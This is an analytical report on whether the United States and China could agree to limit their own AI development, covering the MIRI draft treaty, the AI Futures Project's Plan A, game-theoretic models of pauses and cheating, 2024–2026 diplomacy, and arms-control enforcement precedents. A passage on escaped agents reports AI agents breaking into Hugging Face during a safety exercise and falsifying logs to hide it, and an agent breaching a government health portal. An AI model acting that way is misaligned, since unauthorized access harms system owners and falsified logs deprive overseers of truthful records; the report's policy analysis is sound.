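The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a different schedule. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Development continues more slowly until 2035, pauses at the level of top human experts and restarts in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that the scenario is a recommendation,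 not a prediction.

Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would be allowed only in audited centres. The United States would give up its lead more completely than under the MIRI draft, which would stop progress without requiring the leaders to share what they know. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but also argues that existing AI could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped. If that is right, a pause would do less economic harm than the two governments might fear.

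*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last. A pause holds only while each country would have time to respond if it detected the other secretly advancing. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

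A shorter warning means that the two sides have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Once the warning falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them:

| Assumption | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

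All of these fall well short of Plan A's five years. The exact figures mean little, since Gan assumes what the agreement is worth to each country and leaves out the security risks of inspection. But the mechanism is plausible, and suggests that a long pause would need limits on the number of chips as well as on their use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

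In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By holding China back, American chip controls might therefore give the United States enough time to risk an agreement, but they also make China less willing to sign one.

The restraint regime in *The Closing Window* is based on the MIRI draft and has the same main parts: a cap on training, a requirement to keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres, tracking of new chips and limits on some research. But Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what governments need to do so that they could still stop AI development later, rather than asking them to stop it now. He thinks they would give up fairly little by keeping that option.

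Governments could lose the option of controlling only how a few companies train AI if chips spread too widely, if better methods let people train AI on small groups of chips, or if someone released a dangerous model. They would then also have to control how everyone in the world used AI. Mutual limits therefore depend partly on denying others the means to build or use dangerous AI. The United States and China could both obey a cap on training, and the cap could still fail if a company had already published a dangerous model.

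### Would a freeze resemble the NPT?

| | Who decides | What it limits | What happens to countries that are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China at first | Training, chips and research, for everyone | They stay behind |
| Plan A | The United States and China strike the deal, and other countries help to enforce it | The speed of development, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Their companies catch up |
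| *The Closing Window* | Each government at home, with international checks | Training, chips and research, if governments decide to | They stay behind |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency certifies countries | Chip imports by countries without certified regulation | They get chips if they accept regulation |

The MIRI draft would apply the same training cap to every country, which on paper makes it closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the NPT. But it would preserve an inequality much like the NPT's, because American and Chinese companies have already trained models far above 10²⁴ FLOP and would be allowed to keep running them, while a country without such models would not be allowed to train its own.

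In a third state, a university that owned twenty H100s, worth perhaps $600,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and some of its research could become a crime. The state's government would depend on foreign companies for the best AI, under rules that had no end date and that a two-member council could change. A state that stayed out of the agreement would face export controls on chips and perhaps sanctions.

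Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway. The United States and China could offer them security and access to AI computing for permitted uses, much as the NPT offers help with peaceful nuclear energy. They could also offer to stop advancing their own AI, whereas the NPT never required the nuclear powers to stop advancing their own weapons. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone would get real protection from that, but one that doesn't would mostly see two rich countries keeping their lead. Hatz notes that critics of proposals to control AI through a club of advanced states already object that such a club would preserve its members' lead.

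Plan A treats other countries better because their companies could catch up. But if they did, there would be more developers to watch, and Gan's results for two countries suggest that close competitors have less time to respond to cheating. The terms that seem fairest to other countries might therefore make the agreement harder to maintain.

An agreement that left out all other countries would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped advancing their AI, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore have to deny advanced AI to others to keep their own limits. With nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union could deny others and limit themselves separately, and they agreed on the NPT four years before they first limited their own missiles.

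### Where the argument's fourth step holds

Step 4 of the argument is that limits on advanced AI would bind the United States and China themselves, which is clearly true of mutual limits. The MIRI draft would bind other countries too, but the United States and China would give up the most because they are about to train the models it forbids.

Step 4 is also partly true of denial. A ban on publishing dangerous models would directly bind American and Chinese companies, and would bind the Chinese ones more. If the two countries kept chips from third states, they would lose sales and influence but could still develop whatever AI they liked. That loss is closer to what Russia gave up over Iran. Step 4 is false of the American chip controls, which limit what China can do and leave American developers free to train at home.

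The United States and China could probably cooperate most easily on protecting models from theft by criminals and terrorists. Each could do this without slowing its own research, and each would benefit if the other did it well. But neither would want to show the other exactly how its defences worked.

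## Do the United States and China fear the same danger from AI enough to limit themselves?

So far, this report has treated a limit on a country's own AI as a sacrifice that the country would make only in return for its rival's restraint. The main objection is that the danger may give each country its own reason to accept limits. Some researchers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't reliably stop it. Such a system could threaten both the United States and China, whichever built it. A government that believed this would want to hold back its own developers for its own safety, much as it would shut down a reactor about to melt down without asking its neighbours for anything in return.

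In the cases of Syria and Iran, the danger depended on who had the weapon. France did not think its own warheads endangered France, so it could keep them while pressing Iran not to acquire any. The same reasoning would not justify keeping an AI system that nobody could control.

If the objection is right, step 4 of the argument is still true, because the limits would bind the United States and China. Syria and Iran would also still be weak evidence that Washington and Beijing could agree. But their fear of the same danger would be a separate reason to expect an agreement. Shared fear may have led rivals to cooperate before, if Leopoldo Nuti is right about why the superpowers colluded.

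### How much fear would be enough?

In the earlier worked example, complying with a mutual limit was worth 4 to each power and a successful secret advance was worth 10. Now suppose that nobody detects the advance, but that it may go wrong. With probability q the cheat loses control of what it has built and gets −100. Otherwise it gets the prize, T. The cheat then expects:

T × (1 − q) − 100 × q = T − (T + 100)q

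Complying pays if q is at least (T − 4) / (T + 100):

| Value of a successful secret advance (T) | Lowest chance of disaster (q) at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A government that sees a 6 per cent chance of disaster will comply even without inspectors if the prize is 10. If the prize is 100, a government will cheat unless it thinks disaster is about as likely as success.

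Moderate fear of disaster does little to reduce the need for inspectors when the prize is large. With a prize of 100 and no risk of disaster, complying is better than cheating only if the other side would catch at least 97 per cent of violations. A 20 per cent risk of disaster lowers that threshold to 95 per cent, and a 40 per cent risk lowers it to 84 per cent.

This is a problem for the objection, because q and T tend to rise together. People who expect AI to become powerful enough to escape human control usually also expect it to bring enormous advantages if it stays under control. Convincing a government of the danger may therefore also convince it that the advantages are worth pursuing.

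Each government also has to think about what its rival will do, since its own restraint can't protect it from a disaster that starts in the other country. Suppose that the prize is 10, that being left behind is worth −10 and racing together is worth 1, as before, and that each side's advance carries its own separate risk q. If the rival is racing, the two choices are worth:

Holding back: −10(1 − q) − 100q

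Racing too: (1 − q)² − 100[1 − (1 − q)²]

When q is between about 5 and 11 per cent, each power would hold back if it were confident that the other would, and race if it weren't. Talks and inspections could be very useful in that range, because the two powers mainly lack reassurance. Above 11 per cent, each would hold back even without an agreement.

But leaders may think that being left behind is much worse than −10. If they think it is as bad as losing control, a government that holds back while its rival races is certain to get −100. Racing is then the better choice unless it is certain to end in disaster. Two governments could therefore both be terrified of AI and still race, because each is just as afraid of being left behind by the other.

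### What the two governments have agreed

The example can't show what the American and Chinese governments actually believe, but their conduct offers some clues. Since 2024 they have discussed joint denial, mutual limits and communication, meaning exchanges of information that leave each side free to build what it likes:

| Date | Subject | Kind | What each side has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Mutual limit | Both presidents agreed |
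| May 2026 | Keeping AI models from non-state groups | Denial | American officials described it; China confirmed only a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Regular talks on AI | Communication | Both confirmed it, under different names |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Communication | Both confirmed it |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Mutual limit | American officials described it; China spoke of human control in general |
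| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unclear | Trump announced them without details |

Talks between the United States and China on the dangers of AI started badly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised them at a summit in California in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva the next year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

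In Peru that November, Biden and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons, though reports of its scope differ. The Los Angeles Times describes a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, says the two presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to fire. The second version would allow either country to use AI to spot incoming missiles or advise its commanders.

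On either version, the promise is a mutual limit, and it fits the objection well. A government gains very little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and a mistake would endanger it as much as its enemy. In the example, this belongs near the top of the table, where the prize is so small that even a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify restraint. Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, but neither had much reason to break it. The promise is therefore poor evidence of how the two governments would treat limits on AI systems they badly want.

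The dialogue lapsed after Trump took office in 2025. Sullivan says he urged the new administration to continue it but found the administration "far more laissez-faire". In October 2025 Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) described the White House's response as unclear.

American interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic developed Mythos, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

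That is denial, the kind of cooperation that worked for a time over Syria and Iran, although a ban on publishing dangerous models would be expensive for Chinese companies. China's public account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would talk. He said they should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not mention non-state groups.

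### The September summit and the incident channel

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington for a summit, at the end of which the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

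The American and Chinese accounts differed again, including on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Two days later Guo was still calling the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also said that China wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's preference for the United Nations could become a serious difference, because many proposals for mutual limits begin with a small group, as the MIRI draft does with its two-member council.

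The incident channel doesn't limit anyone's AI, but it might prevent a misunderstanding. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) got into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

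If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, China might think the attack was deliberate. The United States could promptly explain that it was an accident, but it could send the same message if it had ordered the attack. To be believed, it might have to show China records of what the agents did, and those records could reveal how the company's systems work. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies even to a hotline. Triolo makes the related point that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

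On 10 November Bessent described a slightly broader plan. He expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges are still communication, but mutual limits would eventually need something like them, because two governments can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently.

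### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced what sounded like a second mutual limit. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

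The first of those rules would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the second might allow thousands of drones to do so, as long as a person had ordered the operation. The second is more plausible given American policy. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The second rule is also loose, because a person with ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision but would not catch many mistakes.

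China's account did not mention military decisions. Global Times, citing the state news agency, reported only Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control. The American government had not published an account when The Straits Times ran *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the fuller version came mainly from an interview. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

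Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, because it requires little of China and resembles what he told Biden in 2024. But only the American side has described the promise in public, so China could easily disregard it.

Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, and he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China to win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Investors, at least, would probably expect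 limits on training the most capable models to destroy that much value.

It isn't clear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its first session in November or whether the presidents' conversation took its place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to settle the future of their tariff truce.

### Did escaped AI agents change either government's position?

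In 2024 Chinese officials could call runaway AI theoretical because there were few real examples. By the end of 2026 there were several. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data (VOA recounts both incidents).

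Both were small cases of loss of control, in which agents got into outside systems without permission. Neither was a disaster on the scale of the −100 in the example. They also support one part of the objection, that a developer's nationality offers little protection, since American models attacked Hugging Face, an American company.

The incidents probably influenced the agenda. After the September summit, Bessent said that the two governments could discuss how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents, whereas in May he had emphasised criminals and terrorists. One would also expect governments that had just watched agents escape to want an incident channel. But officials were already considering a channel before Trump's visit to Beijing, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos had worried them because of what a hacker could do with it, which is a different danger from a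 model that nobody controls.

The incidents had less effect on how the two governments talked about the pace of development. China rejected a slowdown two months after the Hugging Face attack. Trump resisted new guardrails in September, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. He changed his tone in November, but he had other reasons. Computer outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited construction of data centres.

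Bessent drew almost the opposite lesson from AI attacks. In the CNBC interview, as Frudd quotes it, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) The Hugging Face and Australian cases contradict the first claim. But wanting to stay at the frontier is a natural response for a government that sees escaped agents as a security problem, because better AI may provide better defences. The incidents may therefore have made AI seem both more dangerous and more valuable to American officials.

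### American fears of falling behind

American officials often say that losing the AI race is the greatest danger. In June, Bessent said the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). At the press conference where he announced his joint guardrails, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

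Taken literally, Bessent's September remark matches the version of the example in which being left behind is as bad as a disaster. In that case, no realistic risk of losing control would persuade the United States to stop while China continued. The United States could still accept a mutual limit, but only with very reliable inspections.

Politicians exaggerate, and officials who want money for data centres have reason to make the race sound desperate, but outside experts describe the same mood. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner would take everything. The dialogue that began soon afterwards shows that this opposition was not absolute.

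Bessent's confidence in American companies also challenges the objection more directly, because the objection assumes that an advance is about equally dangerous whoever makes it. An American official might instead think that American developers have a 2 per cent chance of losing control and Chinese developers have a 20 per cent chance. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 100 if control fails, a secret American advance is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, well above the 4 from complying. The official could sincerely fear loss of control and still conclude that the United States should hurry, so that the more careful side gets there first. The danger would then depend on who had the technology, as it did over Syria and Iran.

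### China's objections to slowing down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive" development instead.

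China's apparent refusal was a response to a plan that did not offer equal limits. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten its controls on exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* explains. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the Chinese statement as a reply to that part of his plan. Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials would have had reason to reject it even if they feared losing control as much as Amodei does.

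Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of the dialogue itself. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected American controls to tighten. The new rule on rented chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting and must have confirmed that expectation. Some Chinese academics were more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising after the May summit.

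It's harder to say whether the Chinese government fears loss of control. Sullivan thinks it is less preoccupied than the United States with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so finds the extreme risks abstract. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, says that China sees several races and cares most about using AI in factories and other industries. Others doubt this. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says that many people in the American AI industry suspect China has a secret AGI programme. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that its lack of interest in AGI isn't a strategic choice. He says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

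These readings imply different inspection requirements for an agreement. Suppose that Sullivan and Kennedy are right, and China sees a prize of 10 and a 1 per cent risk of disaster, while the United States sees a prize of 100 and a 20 per cent risk. If the rest of the example stays the same, China does better by complying when the United States can catch at least 62 per cent of Chinese cheating. The United States does better by complying only when China can catch at least 95 per cent of American cheating. The government that feared AI more would also be more tempted to cheat, so China would need better inspectors than the United States. If Remler is right, the Chinese government wants the same prize as the United States, and both sides would need excellent inspectors.

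China could also use the objection as a bargaining position. If only American companies are trying to build the most dangerous systems, China could say that the United States should protect everyone by stopping them, and that China has nothing to give up in return. American officials would be wary, because many of them believe that China claimed to be behind in earlier negotiations, such as those on joining the World Trade Organization, and won concessions that they later regretted.

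### How much do a few months of talks prove?

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to communicate and had made or reported two promises about military uses of AI, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems could become. In September Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

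He may be right, but it is too early to tell. Lyndon Johnson wrote to Alexei Kosygin about the arms race more than five years before the superpowers signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty. Ronald Reagan proposed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles six years before the INF Treaty. Trump and Xi agreed to open their dialogue in May 2026, so even if they eventually reach a treaty, one would not expect it within seven months.

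The talks are weak evidence too, because governments that don't intend to limit themselves may still want to calm markets, learn about a rival's technology or look responsible. The form of Bayes' rule used earlier can give a rough idea of how little has changed. Suppose someone gave the two countries a 20 per cent chance of being able to limit their own AI, and thought talks had a 95 per cent chance of starting if they were able and an 85 per cent chance if they weren't. Suppose also that, even if they were able, there was a 95 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so by now. Together, the start of talks and the lack of a limit so far raise the 20 per cent to 21. These numbers are invented, but it's difficult to choose plausible ones that would change the estimate much.

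Conduct that involved a sacrifice would be more informative. The United States could delay one of its own models in exchange for a Chinese delay, or China could stop its companies from publishing a dangerous model. A government that cared only about the race would be unlikely to do either. Even the incident channel could provide a small test. Australia and Hugging Face had good reason to complain because they were victims. A government would have to be more frightened to tell its main rival that its own developers had lost control of something.

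## What happens when a great power breaks a limit on itself?

When Syria and Iran broke their promises, the great powers could threaten them with Security Council resolutions, sanctions and bombs. These threats work much less well when the violator is a great power with a veto, a large economy and nuclear weapons.

### The violator's vote

Article 27(3) is the UN Charter's only rule against judging one's own case. It requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, mostly under Chapter VI, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

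Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) argues that this makes the rule almost worthless, because a violator loses nothing by abstaining. Under Chapter VI the Council can urge the parties to negotiate or accept arbitration, but if they refuse, the Council seems to need Chapter VII to compel them. The argument is slightly too harsh, because the Council can also order an investigation under Chapter VI, and a government with something to hide could lose a lot from that.

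Suppose the United States had evidence that China was secretly training a forbidden AI model, and asked the Council to investigate. China would have to abstain if the Council treated the request as a Chapter VI matter. But Russia would not be a party to the dispute, so it could veto the investigation on China's behalf. If the investigation went ahead and found the model, China could veto any sanctions.

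In practice the Council ignores the rule. Britain abstained in 1947 in its disputes with Albania and Egypt, but Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists no permanent member that did so in the following decades. The last Council member to abstain on these grounds was Argentina in 1960, after Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann on its territory. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine in March 2014, nobody in the chamber said it should have abstained. The other permanent members have little reason to insist, since they might be the accused next time. Kato (2025) points out in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has made the rule more topical, but reviving it would not limit the veto under Chapter VII.

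Governments can impose sanctions without the UN Security Council, but a great power can often find other customers or retaliate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves and stopped buying most of its oil, but China and India bought much of that oil instead. China can retaliate more forcefully than Russia. In October 2025 it announced tighter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. Within weeks, the United States suspended one of its own new export controls in return for China delaying the rare earth controls.

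### Four breaches and what followed

| | How the breach came to light | How long that took | Main response | Did it restore compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1975 | A leak, then a defector | 4 years to suspicion, 14 to good evidence | Private pressure, then visits to laboratories | Partly, after the Soviet Union fell |
| Russia's banned missile (INF Treaty) | American intelligence on test flights | About 6 years to a public accusation | Talks, minor sanctions, American withdrawal in 2019 | No |
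| Russia's suspension of New START, 2023 | Russia announced it | No time | The United States withheld its own data | No |
| Nerve-agent poisonings, 2018 and 2020 | The victims fell ill | Days | Expulsions, sanctions, loss of a seat at the OPCW | No |

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate it, but then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. Stronger evidence of the programme came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989.

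Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they needed on other issues. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but Russia never opened its military ones and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

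The convention allows any party to complain to the Security Council. Nobody did so until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The ten elected members abstained, and several of them said Russia had offered no credible evidence. The three Western permanent members voted against the proposal, which would have failed even without their vetoes. But they could have vetoed an investigation of a well-founded complaint just as easily.

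Russia's breach of the INF Treaty was hard to prove. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, but its inspections had ended in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia tested a missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested the same missile at a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible alone, and only the two together showed that Russia had a banned weapon. The United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

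Five years later the United States left the treaty and within weeks tested a type of missile the treaty had banned. The withdrawal punished Russia only by freeing the United States to do the same. It also suited American planners who wanted such missiles in Asia, because China had never been bound by the treaty and had built many. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either, as Scher and colleagues note in the MIRI draft.

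Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range nuclear forces. They paused inspections during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded proportionately by no longer sending Russia data, but this left both governments knowing less about each other's forces. The treaty expired three years later with inspections still suspended.

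The poisonings became public fastest. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists found that they had been poisoned with a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. More than 20 governments expelled a total of about 150 Russian officials. In 2020 a German military laboratory found the same type of agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks.

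In November 2023 Russia failed to win enough votes to stay on the OPCW's Executive Council, and it had no veto to block the result. Van Schaack observed that during the Syrian war, small and middling states sometimes took the lead in bodies like this when the Security Council was stuck. Losing the seat reduced Russia's influence but didn't take away any of its weapons. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia also denied.

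These cases may make enforcement look weaker than it is, because they are famous partly for having gone badly. A fifth case ended better. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. The pressure took six years to work, and it worked because the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty and could get it only from the United States.

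### How quickly would the other side have to respond?

A six-year delay over a radar did the United States little harm, but a similar delay over a secret AI project might be disastrous. Gan's model of an AI pause, described earlier, calculates how much time the injured side would have. The only punishment in the model is to stop complying too, as the United States did over the INF Treaty.

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that cheats makes most of its early progress by absorbing what the leader already knows. That progress slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

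Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. Gan derives these values from assumptions about costs, the benefits of control, and a chance of catastrophe of 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. The argument then runs as follows:

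1. A cheat that is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. A cheat that isn't caught gets 3.2.
2. Complying is worth 2.5, so it pays if the chance of being caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. This is the same formula as in the earlier worked example, with a smaller prize.
3. If monitors make m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383 / w.
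4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.
5. Steps 3 and 4 are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months.

As the stock of chips grows, the follower's catch-up time drops below this limit after 18.9 months, which is why the pause in the main example ends then. That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

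| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| It takes one month to restart after detecting a breach | 14.8 |
| It takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
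| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | The pause never starts |

The earlier cases make the rows on restarting the most worrying. After accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the United States took five years to leave it. In Gan's example, two months of the same hesitation would shorten the pause by eight months.

The example also makes an optimistic assumption about the temptation to cheat. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the two sides would need a window of 12.5 months, and the pause could never start. If deterrence fails, a government that cheats will succeed about two times in three, because the chance of detection is only 32 per cent.

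The threat of punishment must also be believable. In the main example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so it will restart. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join that race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less deadly and the threat to restart becomes believable, but the pause can then hold only until the tenth month. Fear of catastrophe can therefore give two governments a reason to pause and also make it harder for either to punish the other for restarting.

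Gan's model also assumes that a country loses as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in the main example, a leader that waited out a planned three-year pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, because the leader does research much faster. How soon the follower could pass the frontier matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. If it is, a response that was fast enough in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the second.

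Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, and he wants governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on a scale of penalties, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. The scale would give governments options between doing nothing and ending the agreement, though trade penalties would still invite retaliation.

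### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, which would cap AI training under a council that starts with only the United States and China, at least sets short deadlines. A government accused of a breach by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council calls for an inspection, the host has to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore be inside a suspicious site in about a week.

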